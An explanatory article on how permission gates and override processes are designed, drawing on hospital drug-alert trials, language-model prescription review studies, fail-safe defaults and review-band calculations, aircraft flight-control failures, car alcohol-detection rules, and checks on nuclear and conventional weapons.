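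The same group also tested a milder measure. NSAIDs, anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, can also cause bleeding in patients on warfarin. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two warnings about this combination. The control group saw a standard commercial message that needed no reply. The other group had to respond, and the trial's registry entry, *warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs nsaid customized alert*, specifies that the alert asked for a "reason for override".

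Asking for a reason made no detectable difference. Clinicians gave the desired response to 25% of the customised alerts and 28% of the standard ones. The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customised alert, with a margin of error from 0.69 to 2.16. The result is therefore compatible with either a modest benefit or a considerable harm.

Together, the trials suggest that an alert changes behaviour when a doctor cannot get past it just by entering an answer. The comparison is imperfect because the trials involved different drugs and control groups.

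### What an override costs and what it records

A hospital that blocks an order has to decide how a doctor with a good reason can override the block. A more demanding process deters more careless overrides, but it also slows justified ones. The process also determines what the hospital can later learn about why its doctors overrode the block.

| Route past the alert or block | Cost to the doctor | Record it leaves |
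| --- | --- | --- |
| Typed or selected reason | A few seconds | The stated reason, which may be empty of content |
| Call to a pharmacist | Minutes, if someone answers | Often only that the call took place |
| Second signature | A wait for a colleague's decision | Two names and a decision |
| Emergency access | A few seconds, and perhaps an explanation later | The user, patient, time and reason, for a reviewer to examine |

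An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai uses a rule-based prescription gate with three levels. A reminder only informs the doctor. A warning requires the doctor to change the prescription or enter a reason, and a mandatory alert holds the prescription until the doctor changes it. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied all of the hospital's roughly 2.56 million outpatient and emergency prescriptions from 2024. The system flagged 123,914 of them. Doctors dropped or replaced 1% of the prescriptions with a reminder, 54% of those with a warning and 97% of those with a mandatory alert.

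The differences are large, but the hospital did not assign the levels at random. If it reserved the mandatory level for the clearest errors, doctors would have corrected more of those errors anyway.

The hospital stopped only 3% of the prescriptions for which a doctor had entered a reason, against 41% of those without one. The system forwarded the reason to a pharmacist if one was online, but issued the prescription if the pharmacist did not answer within 30 seconds. Only 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions reached a pharmacist, and 295 of those timed out. Pharmacists disapproved of 220. Doctors rejected the pharmacist's decision in 60 of those cases, and 58 of these prescriptions were issued.

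Tang and colleagues count a flagged prescription that never went out as a success, whether or not the flag was right. A nasal spray shows the weakness of that measure. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists revised the spray's dose rule for children aged 3 to 11. Until then the system had flagged two to four prescriptions for the spray a month because of the dose, and in May it flagged 3,022. Doctors had presumably prescribed the spray in much the same way before the change. The new rule may well have been better, but the number of "irrational" prescriptions depended on which rule the pharmacists set.

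At Hokkaido, a doctor who wants to override a serious interaction alert must phone a pharmacist for a password that changes daily, then select a reason on the screen. The system logged 1,449 alerts over a year, but many came from repeat attempts at the same order. Some doctors clicked "cancel" thinking it would dismiss the alert, and cancelled the prescription instead. After the researchers merged the repeats, 170 alerts remained, and doctors overrode 65% of them.

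Those doctors almost certainly saw the warning. The medical records showed no harm from the drug pairs up to 28 months later, which suggests that many of the overrides were sound, although 111 prescriptions are too few to rule out a rare reaction. The hospital learned little about why the doctors overrode the warning, because nearly all of them chose "others" as their reason, and the system recorded that it had issued a password but not what the pharmacist had said.

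Doctors also had to phone to override the duplicate-test block, and they did so for only 3% of blocked orders. The gap between 3% and 65% probably has more to do with what each gate blocked than with the phone call. Doctors who order a test twice have often forgotten the first order and can use its result, but they may prescribe two conflicting drugs deliberately. The duplicate-test block saved $183,586 in materials and laboratory labour over two years. That figure leaves out the time doctors spent on the phone, and the override rate doesn't show how many doctors went without a test they needed because calling was too much trouble.

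It may be possible to prevent unintentional duplicate orders without a warning that the doctor has to dismiss. The emergency department in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* put a red highlight around the checkbox of any test already ordered during the visit, so the doctor saw it before choosing the test. Unintentional duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for scans, with no significant change for drugs. In *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), a hospital in the Bronx required clinicians to enter the patient's initials and year of birth before placing an order, and near-miss orders for the wrong patient fell by 35% over eight weeks. Both measures target slips, which doctors will gladly correct once they notice them, and would do less to prevent deliberate choices.

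A hospital can also make it easier for doctors to consult a pharmacist. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use* describes a plan for an 18-month randomised trial in which the alert includes a button for asking a specialist pharmacist to review the prescription. The doctor does not have to find a phone number or wait on the line, and the request leaves a record.

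**Second signatures.** A second signature goes further than a call, because the order cannot proceed until another person approves it. That person needs time to think, but Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Construction and refined management of a pre-prescription review system* that large Chinese hospitals can handle more than 10,000 prescriptions a day, which leaves a pharmacist about 30 seconds for each. The reviewer must also be on duty. At the children's hospital in *Pre-prescription review system improves prescription safety, efficiency, and cost-effectiveness in pediatric outpatients*, four pharmacists review prescriptions from 8 a.m. to 5.30 p.m. every day, so an order at midnight needs some other arrangement. *The role of digital pharmaceutical governance in alleviating health inequality* describes how the Chinese city of Sanya pools its reviewers at a remote centre, where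 expert pharmacists advise on complicated prescriptions from local clinics that may have none of their own.

Some systems offer emergency access, often called "break the glass", which lets a doctor proceed immediately and justify the decision afterwards. Strom's block did not, so a doctor with an urgent order outside the one listed exception had to reach a pharmacist first. Emergency access might have prevented the four delays, but it might also have weakened the block, since a busy doctor could use it to skip the call. Deterring such misuse depends on someone reviewing the records and questioning doctors who use emergency access too freely.

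Emergency access makes the most sense when delaying an order could be more dangerous than the order itself. It would add little to the methotrexate block, because the doctor usually has time to phone first.

Hard stops probably need to be rare to work. One study in a review covered by TechTarget attributed clinicians' acceptance of its hard stops to how seldom they appeared. If a hospital blocks every doubtful order, doctors may learn to get around all its blocks, including the important ones.

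### Checks that use machine learning

Many alerts fail because a fixed rule ignores the patient's circumstances, so researchers have begun to test models that can use more of the patient's record. The tests differ in whether the model was given live orders and whether it could stop one, and both differences matter a great deal for a permission gate.

The system that Gui and colleagues describe has screened prescriptions at a hospital in Chongqing since November 2020, using more than 2.6 million rules and a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. If it flags a prescription, the doctor can change it or send it with a reason to a pharmacist, who decides whether to approve it. The share of outpatient prescriptions that met the hospital's standards rose from 92.5% to 96.4% after the automated check and to 99.9% after the pharmacists' review. These figures don't show how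 much the machine-learning model contributed beyond the ordinary rules. Gui and colleagues take the falling share of low-severity alerts as evidence that pointless alerts became less common, but a severe alert can be false too. The total number of prescription alerts rose by 70% between 2021 and 2024.

Language models have mostly been used to advise clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes one called AI Consult, which was used during real visits at clinics run by the Nairobi company Penda Health. Clinicians used the first version in only about 60% of visits. Penda then rebuilt it to run in the background and check the clinician's notes at set points. It gives feedback, but the clinician makes the decision.

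Other researchers tested language models on past prescriptions, where the models' mistakes could not affect patients. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, ran a fairly small open model on 213 prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital. It flagged 77, including all 62 that experts had judged inappropriate; the other 15 were false alerts. Two junior pharmacists found 55% of the inappropriate prescriptions on their own. With the model's help, they found 98% in about half the time. They also accepted 5 of the 15 false alerts, so human review removed only some of the model's mistakes.

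A smaller share of the model's flags would be correct in ordinary use, because inappropriate prescriptions are less common there than in the sample, where they made up 29%. Liu and colleagues calculate that the share would fall from about 80% to 53% if one prescription in ten were inappropriate, and to 35% if one in twenty were. The base rate had the same effect on the bank's blocked payments.

When errors are rarer, a gate must wrongly flag a smaller share of safe prescriptions to keep the same share of its alerts correct. *Natural Language Processing for Enhanced Clinical Decision Support in Allergy Verification* compared a language-processing system's output with human review of 80,917 hospital prescriptions. The system correctly identified 78 prescriptions for a drug to which the patient had a recorded allergy, missed 25 and raised 19 false alerts. About 80% of its alerts were correct,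 the same share as for Liu's model, although only about 1 prescription in 800 contained the error. It wrongly flagged just 0.02% of the safe prescriptions, compared with 10% for Liu's model. At Liu's rate, it would have raised about 8,000 false alerts.

The two systems were doing different jobs, and an allergy is easier to define than an inappropriate prescription. Still, a model that performs well on a sample full of errors could overwhelm doctors with warnings on a normal day. Speed is another obstacle. Liu's model took 15 to 30 seconds per prescription, but the researchers left this out of the timings because they had run the model in advance. Doctors would notice the delay if they had to wait for a gate to clear each order.

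Results on harder cases were weaker. For *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 patient cases containing 91 errors and gave them to pharmacists and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. When the model worked alone, only 35% of the problems it raised were real. Pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model, a difference that could be due to chance. They found fewer of the dosing errors with the model (43%) than without it (52%).

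In Huang, Sun and Liu's *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (2026), five chat models found between 45% and 70% of the problems in 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacy competition. The main score counted only the real problems listed in the answer key, so a model could have raised any number of false alerts without lowering its score. The lowest-scoring model, GPT-4o mini, was small and already old, and newer models might do considerably better.

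Better models may not solve the problem if they lack information about the patient. Liu's model was given each prescription on its own, without the patient's allergies, earlier drugs or kidney results. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave their system real patient records from north-west England, and an expert clinician assessed its advice for 277 patients. Most of its failures came from poor reasoning about context rather than missing knowledge of drugs. It applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, was too confident when the facts were uncertain, and misunderstood how the health service delivers care. Doctors give much the same reasons for overriding the older alerts, such as that the rule is correct in general but this patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble.

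## What the gate should do when it is unsure or broken

A gate needs a default for actions it cannot judge. It may be unable to judge an action for several reasons, and a default that suits one reason can be dangerous for another.

### Different kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a bank's calibrated model gives a payment a score of 0.1. The gate is working properly but the evidence is mixed, and the bank can apply the cost rule to a 10% risk as it would to any other.

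Suppose a flood damages a town, and hundreds of customers send large sums to builders and hotels they have never paid before. The training data contain no payments like these. The model still scores each one, but without records of similar payments, the bank can't tell whether a score of 0.1 means a 10% risk. Some scores may be close to 0 or 1 and look quite certain. A threshold on the score cannot catch this problem, so the bank needs a separate test of how closely a payment resembles the ones the model learned from.

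Inputs can also be missing or contradict each other. The name-checking service may be down, or two databases may give different ages for the receiving account. Software can detect these faults fairly easily. The right response depends on whether the gate can decide without the affected input.

If the bank blocked every payment it was unsure about, it would cut off the flooded town just when people needed to pay for repairs and rooms. If it allowed them all, a criminal could get a payment through by disabling the name-checking service. Either default would also ignore what the model had learned about the payment that scored 0.1.

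### Denying by default

The standard practice in computer security is for a gate to refuse when it is unsure or broken. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles. Under this principle, a system should list the people who may open a file and refuse everyone else, rather than listing the people it must keep out.

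The argument depends on which mistakes someone will notice. If an administrator leaves a name off a list of permitted users, the person who can't get in will complain, and the administrator will correct the list. Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of failure "a safe situation". If the administrator leaves a name off a list of banned users, that person gets in, and nobody may ever find out.

This works well for files because a refusal usually does little harm. The user can open the file later, but nobody can take back a secret once an intruder has read it. A refusal often does more harm when the action is urgent. In Strom's warfarin trial, doctors knew about each block at once, but four patients still had their treatment delayed. Noticing a false block quickly helps the hospital repair its gate, but it does much less for a patient whose treatment has already been delayed.

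Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles, including this one, as warnings rather than absolute rules. They also count "denial of use", in which an intruder stops legitimate users from using a system, as a security violation. A gate that blocks everything when it breaks gives an attacker an easy way to cause such a violation.

The right default can also depend on who is asking. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave. People can die if the door won't open from the inside during a fire, which is much worse than the nuisance of being unable to enter from the street.

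Under the cost rule, a bank whose fraud model has crashed may do better to fail open, letting payments through unchecked, than to block them. With no score, the bank's best estimate of the risk is the base rate, which was 1 fraudulent payment in 1,000 in the earlier invented example. If each fraud costs 500 and each false block costs 50, passing 1,000 payments would cost about 500, while blocking them all would cost 49,950. Failing open is cheaper until the share of fraud reaches 50/550, or about 9%.

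That calculation assumes the outage doesn't change who is paying. Criminals who know the gate is down will hurry to exploit the outage, and the share of payments that are fraudulent could rise far above its usual level. The bank can limit the damage by failing open only for small payments to familiar payees.

### When to ask a reviewer

A gate can also hold the action and ask a person to decide. Researchers call this a *reject option*, because the machine declines to classify the case. The standard rule for using it comes from C. K. Chow, whose early work on the subject dealt with character recognition.

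The cost rule compared the expected loss from passing an action, *p* × *L*, with the expected loss from blocking it, (1 − *p*) × *B*. Review adds a third option. If we assume for now that the reviewer is always right, the expected loss from this option is just the cost of the review, *r*.

Review is cheaper than passing when *r* < *p* × *L*, or *p* > *r*/*L*. It is cheaper than blocking when *r* < (1 − *p*) × *B*, or *p* < 1 − *r*/*B*. Together these give the rule:

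**review when *p* is between *r*/*L* and 1 − *r*/*B***

The gate should pass actions below this band and block those above it. With *L* = 500, *B* = 50 and *r* = 10, the band runs from 2% to 80%. Without a reviewer, the gate would block everything above 9%. The top of the band is high because a false block loses five times as much as a review does, so even an action that is 75% likely to be harmful is worth checking.

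If a review costs 60, the formula gives the band a lower limit of 12% and an upper limit of −20%, so no action qualifies for review and the gate should return to its single 9% threshold. A band exists only when the review cost *r* is less than *B* × *L* / (*B* + *L*), which is about 45 here. That is the expected loss from deciding without a review when the risk is exactly 9%, and the most a perfect review could save.

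*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for the simpler case in which each error costs 1 and a review costs *c*. The machine should send a case to review when the probability is between *c* and 1 − *c*. The paper also points out that the machine only needs to know which range the probability falls in. In the example above, a payment goes to review whether its risk is 5% or 50%.

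The ranges still have to be right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which it calls impossible in practice. The problem is especially serious for cases unlike the training data. During the flood, a payment could score 1% and go straight through even though nobody knows the real risk. The bank should send such payments to review because they are unusual, whatever they score.

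**Delay.** *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in a form that lets the cost of a review vary from case to case. Waiting time is one reason it would vary. Suppose each minute in the reviewer's queue adds 1 to the basic cost of 10. With a 20-minute queue, the band shrinks to between 6% and 40%. With a queue longer than about 35 minutes, no payment is worth reviewing. For a patient with a serious infection, each minute could add far more to the cost, and the band would close much sooner.

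**Mistakes.** Reviewers can also be wrong, like the junior pharmacists in Shanghai who accepted some of a language model's false alerts. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of harmful actions and wrongly stops a share *s* of harmless ones, the expected cost of a review becomes

*r* + *p* × *m* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *s* × *B*

Comparing this with the costs of passing and blocking gives the last row of the table. All rows use *L* = 500 and *B* = 50.

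| Review | Pass below | Send to review | Block above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costs 10, always right | 2% | 2% to 80% | 80% |
| Costs 30, always right | 6% | 6% to 40% | 40% |
| Costs 60, always right | 9% | never | 9% |
| Costs 10, misses 20% of harmful actions and stops 10% of harmless ones | 3.7% | 3.7% to 24% | 24% |

The reviewer's mistakes mostly lower the top of the band of harm probabilities in which the gate should ask for review, because each harmful action the reviewer releases adds a loss of 500. If an action is 60% likely to be harmful, the gate should send it to a perfect reviewer, but with this reviewer it should block the action.

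The gate also needs a rule for when nobody answers in time. The Shanghai eye hospital's system issued the prescription in that case, but a gate with a usable score can do better by going back to its single threshold. In the example, it should then release a held payment with a 5% risk but not one with a 40% risk.

### Aircraft with faulty sensors

An aircraft cannot stop in the air while someone checks a sensor. On some airliners, including the Airbus A330, computers normally limit the pilots' commands. Even if a pilot holds the stick fully back, the computers keep the aircraft from *stalling*, which happens when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep and the wings lose lift.

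On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of Air France 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the flight-control system, as designed, rejected the speed readings, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode with fewer protections. The gate had failed open, so when one of the pilots then raised the nose too far, the computers no longer prevented a stall. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

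The crew still had a stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning, even if the aircraft was still stalled. This default was dangerous because the pilots could not tell from the silence alone whether the danger had passed or the data had become unusable.

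Keeping the protections on could have been dangerous, because the computers had no reliable speed reading. Less than eight months earlier, another A330 had dived because of false data.

That aircraft was Qantas flight 72, cruising to Perth at 37,000 feet. One of its three air-data units began sending false spikes in its angle-of-attack data, labelled as valid, and two minutes later the computers pitched the aircraft down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), lists at least 119 people as injured, 12 of them seriously.

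The A330's computers compared three angle-of-attack values. If one of the two main values suddenly deviated from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single spike but could fail if another arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. The ATSB found no other case of this flaw affecting an aircraft's path in more than 28 million flight hours. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests had not revealed the flaw, and Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

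The two accidents suggest opposite changes to the design. Keeping the protections on through doubtful readings might have saved Air France 447, but they would then act on false data more often. Switching them off more readily would leave more crews without them. Better detection of false data helps with both problems, as does telling the crew plainly what has failed. On Air France 447, the systems display showed no clear message that the computers had found conflicting speeds.

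The Boeing 737 MAX had a weaker check. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the aircraft's tail surface itself instead of screening the pilots' commands, so it was not strictly a permission gate, but it could work against those commands. The FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, found that false data from a single angle-of-attack sensor could make MCAS push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this with the electric trim switch, MCAS pushed again five seconds after they released the switch. The movements added up until the pilots could not hold the nose up with the control column alone. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

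Boeing had relied on the pilots as a backup. According to Business Jet Traveler, a congressional investigation found that the company wrongly assumed pilots could overcome a malfunction in a system most of them barely knew about.

The redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it must leave the pilots enough control to fly the aircraft. The FAA also required that safety not depend on how fast the crew responds to any foreseeable stabiliser failure.

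MCAS now does nothing when its two sensors disagree, since it cannot determine which one is wrong. This default is reasonable because the aircraft rarely needs MCAS. Without it, the control column feels lighter than the rules allow, but only in unusual conditions such as an approaching stall.

### A system that waits until the last moment

The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision system takes the controls of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, so like MCAS, it does more than veto. Its designers were unusually explicit about what it should do when unsure. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) lists three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions, which is the system's purpose. The system may act only when it is reasonably certain that it won't make the situation worse.

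The order makes more sense given that fighter pilots often fly low or dive steeply on purpose. A system that pulled the aircraft up each time would ruin the mission. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* adds that pilots turn off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them unprotected. Unnecessary pull-ups can also distract or disorient them. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

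The system projects the aircraft's path over a digital map of the terrain. It also calculates an automatic recovery, in which the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, and starts it at the last moment it would still work. By then, the pilot is much less likely to be diving on purpose, so waiting provides better evidence, much as a review would, and does no harm while a recovery is still possible.

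An experimental F-16 made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries during development, and Skoog reports that its ground collision avoidance system prevented the loss of the test aircraft in 1995. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force laboratory that managed the development, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Those figures include only successes, and a full comparison would also need the number of times the system took control when it should not have.

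### Alcohol detection in new cars

American courts and states already require some convicted drunk drivers to use alcohol interlocks. In 2021 Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, to require technology in all new passenger cars that detects an impaired driver without the driver doing anything, and then prevents or limits driving.

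The rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026) reports that a House attempt to cut off its funding failed 268 to 164 in January 2026. But *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the technology, reports that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule by late October.

The US regulator, NHTSA, says the technology for detecting impaired drivers isn't ready. Its February report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), states that no system in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal limit. NHTSA warns that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers wrongly stopped and impaired drivers missed. That estimate looks too low, because Americans make about 227 billion driving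 trips a year, and errors on 0.1% of them would total 227 million.

Nearly all of those blocks would be false, because drunk driving is a small share of all driving. The report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about 1 for every 1,800 trips. If the technology were right 99.9% of the time for both sober and impaired drivers, it would correctly stop about 127 million trips and wrongly stop about 227 million, so almost two in three blocks would be mistakes. A sober driver making three trips a day would be wrongly stopped about once a year.

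That could still be worthwhile. Crashes involving a driver over the limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, and NHTSA puts the social cost of deaths in alcohol-related crashes at about $165 billion, or roughly $1,300 for each of the 127 million impaired trips. If the blocks prevented nearly all of that loss, they would be worthwhile as long as the average false block cost less than about $730. Many false blocks would mean only a taxi fare or a late start at work, but a driver blocked while fleeing a wildfire could die.

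At 99% accuracy, there would be ten times as many false blocks, and the break-even cost would fall to about $70. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9%. The break-even figures are rough because they combine data from different years, leave out injuries, and don't account for drunk drivers who find another car when theirs won't start.

A larger share of blocks will be correct when breath-test locks are fitted only to convicted drivers' cars, because those drivers are probably much more likely than average to try to drive drunk.

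If the car refuses to start when its sensor is broken, it strands sober drivers, but if it starts anyway, a drunk driver may only need to cover the sensor to get past the check. One compromise would be to allow a limited number of starts after a fault, with a warning to get the sensor repaired.

The default also has to change once the car is moving, because failing closed, which can be safe in a driveway, could cause a crash on a motorway. NHTSA thinks preventing movement is likely to be effective when the system detects alcohol before the trip begins, but warns that stopping a car in its lane "may lead to significant unintended consequences".

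### Choosing a default

The designer of a gate can work through five questions in order. The answers may differ between actions that pass through the same gate.

1. **Reversibility.** Work out whether anyone can undo a false pass or a false block. If only one is permanent, the default should usually avoid that one. A bank can release a held payment tomorrow, but it often cannot recover money it has sent.
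2. **The cost of delay.** Estimate the harm from waiting a minute, an hour and a day. If waiting is cheap, the gate can hold the action while it gathers more evidence. If delay quickly becomes as dangerous as the action, the gate should fail open or give the initiator emergency access.
3. **Who bears each error.** Count the losses to everyone, including people outside the transaction. A bank that refunds fraud but doesn't pay for a customer's lost house purchase will tend to fail closed too often. A driver who could choose the default for an alcohol lock might ignore the risk to everyone else on the road.
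4. **Whether a reviewer can answer in time.** Calculate the review band using the waiting time at three in the morning as well as at noon, and the reviewer's actual error rate. Decide in advance what happens if no one answers.
5. **Whether an attacker can cause the failure.** If the initiator can break the gate and benefit, failing open provides a way around it. If an outsider wants to stop everyone's work, failing closed provides the means. This can overturn the earlier answers, because they may rely on a base rate that no longer holds when an attacker chooses the moment.

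Suppose a hospital's drug interaction checker fails overnight, and a doctor orders an urgent antibiotic for a patient with a serious infection. Either a missed interaction or a missed treatment could cause permanent harm, but delay is dangerous and the pharmacist may be busy. Sabotage of the checker is unlikely. The system should probably let the order through, warn the doctor clearly that it has not checked for interactions, and put the order at the top of the pharmacist's list.

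During the same outage, another doctor orders daily methotrexate for arthritis. That order should wait, because the patient loses little by starting treatment a day later and a mistaken daily dose could be fatal.

The organisation has to test whichever default the designer chooses by making the gate fail. Engineers can disconnect a database, give two sensors conflicting values, supply false data marked as valid, and leave the reviewer's phone unanswered. They need to check what happens to the action itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends similar failure experiments for software that controls AI coding agents, and warns that a review can record a rejection without preventing the action. Tests should also combine faults and vary their timing, since the A330's computers could handle one spike but not every pair of spikes.

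The test should check whether the gate's users can tell when it has stopped working. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that NHTSA proposed a similar safeguard in November for automatic emergency brakes, which are not permission gates because they act on their own. The systems would have to detect their own malfunctions and warn the driver.

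Dangerous failures can be tested gradually. Skoog's plan for the fighter system was to simulate every run before flying it. Pilots would then aim an F-16 at a mountain, starting with a margin of at least four seconds before recovery became impossible and reducing it in steps to no less than 1.5 seconds. The control room could call off a run at any point, and the crew could stop the sequence if they became uncomfortable.

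## Gates on the use of weapons

A nuclear weapon must work whenever the country's leader orders its use, and never otherwise. In the early 1990s, the political scientist Peter Feaver centred his account of nuclear command on this *always/never* problem. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) revisits Feaver's framework to explain how newer nuclear states control their arsenals.

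The cost rule is little help here, because both losses are enormous. A false pass could start a nuclear war, and so could a false block, since an enemy that expected the weapons to fail might risk striking first. Moving a threshold would make one error less likely but the other more likely, so designers need a check that makes both rare.

### A lock that checks authority

The *permissive action link* is a lock on the weapon itself that, according to War on the Rocks, keeps the warhead from arming until someone enters the correct code. President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which allied forces would have delivered in a war. A crew receives the code with a genuine order, so a thief or rogue officer who doesn't have the code cannot arm the weapon.

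The lock checks only authority. If a president orders a strike in a rage, or because a radar has misidentified the moon as missiles, the correct code still arms the weapon. The Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a major training to launch Minuteman missiles, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

The lock can also cause a false block if the code never arrives, for instance because an attack has killed the leaders or cut their communications. British submarines carry no such lock, so a crew could fire even if nobody in London were left to send a code. President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. In a later essay, Arceneaux argues that states that give this authority to lower-level commanders early in a crisis endanger strategic stability.

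People who fear a false block may also defeat the lock themselves. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the missiles' unlocking code at eight zeros until 1977 so that the lock would not delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

### A gate that applies the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed an "ethical governor" to judge whether a particular attack is lawful, which a code cannot do. He meant it for armed robots, where the robot's software, rather than a person, proposes the attack. The governor is relevant here because people can override it, and because a later proposal adapts the idea to attacks that humans order.

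Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, set out the design. The governor works in this order:

1. The robot's control software proposes a lethal action, such as firing on a group of fighters.
2. The governor collects the evidence about the target, its location and what lies nearby.
3. It compares the evidence with a stored set of constraints, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Some constraints prohibit an attack, for example on a cemetery. Others require one, for example on a specified kind of target inside a specified zone.
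4. It suppresses the action if any prohibition applies, or if no constraint requires the attack.
5. If the action survives, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and an aiming point that keep the harm proportionate to the military gain. If it finds none, it suppresses the action.

Each constraint contains a logical formula for the software, a description in words for people, and a switch that turns it on or off for a given mission. A second component, the *responsibility adviser*, uses the descriptions. Before a mission, it shows the operator what the robot will have authority to do and prompts the operator to accept responsibility for it. If the operator later wants to override a suppression, the adviser identifies the constraint that the attack would break. The operator must explicitly accept responsibility, and the system records the override. Arkin, Wagner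 and Duncan describe a prototype of the adviser in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*.

Arkin's system would record the name of the person who overrode it and the specific rule they set aside. This is a better record than many hospitals keep. At Hokkaido, doctors mostly chose "others" as their reason for overriding a drug alert. But a good record does not make the override right, and an operator under fire may accept responsibility as quickly as a doctor clicks through a warning.

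The fifth step, which compares civilian deaths with military gain, is the hardest to defend. Someone has to give the software a number for each, and lawyers have never agreed on how many bystanders' lives a command post is worth. The earlier steps depend on the robot identifying people and places correctly. If it mistakes farmers for fighters, the governor can apply every rule properly and still permit the attack.

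### A gate with a short list

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a simple gate that blocks human-ordered strikes when it detects protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites such as hospitals, or signs of surrender. They call this "minimally-just" AI and argue that a narrow, fixed list leaves less room for the machine to introduce fatal errors of its own.

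Suppose an officer orders a missile strike on a warehouse. The targeting staff send the missile the location and a description of what should be there. As the missile approaches, its camera detects a red cross on the roof that the staff did not expect. The missile abandons the attack and logs the reason. If the camera had detected nothing on the missile's list of things that stop an attack, the strike would have gone ahead.

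The suppressor is a veto-only gate. It blocks a weapon from firing only when there is a positive reason to do so, whereas Arkin's governor blocks firing by default.

A missile cannot pause in flight while a reviewer decides, so "stop" has to mean something like steering it to empty ground. The staff would need to choose that ground before launch.

The list also covers fewer disasters than its supporters hope. Galliott and Scholz open with several attacks that AI might have prevented, including one in which a guided bomb hit a railway bridge as a passenger train crossed it. The suppressor they describe would probably not have stopped that bomb, because a train carries no protected symbol and a bridge may be a lawful target.

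Whether a gate would prevent an attack on a hospital depends on what it checks and what data it has. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building that the Taliban had seized. The US military's investigation found that the hospital was on the no-strike list, that the crew had taken off without the list, and that they could not readily see a red cross or red crescent on the building at night. A gate that relied on detecting those symbols would therefore probably have missed the hospital. Checking the coordinates against the no-strike list would have caught the mistake, but only if someone had loaded the list or the gate blocked firing without one.

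**Fake symbols.** An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. The laws of war forbid this, but some fighters will do it anyway. Galliott and Scholz reply that the weapon reacts only to a symbol that the targeting staff did not expect. If the staff have already seen the cross, checked with the Red Cross and concluded that it is false, they can mark it as expected. A new fake may protect the store once, but the staff will then learn of it from the log.

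This answer deals with most of the problem, but it lets the attacking side override the gate. An officer who wants to hit a real hospital can declare its symbol expected. The gate would then stop honest mistakes but not deliberate crimes, although it would leave a record for investigators.

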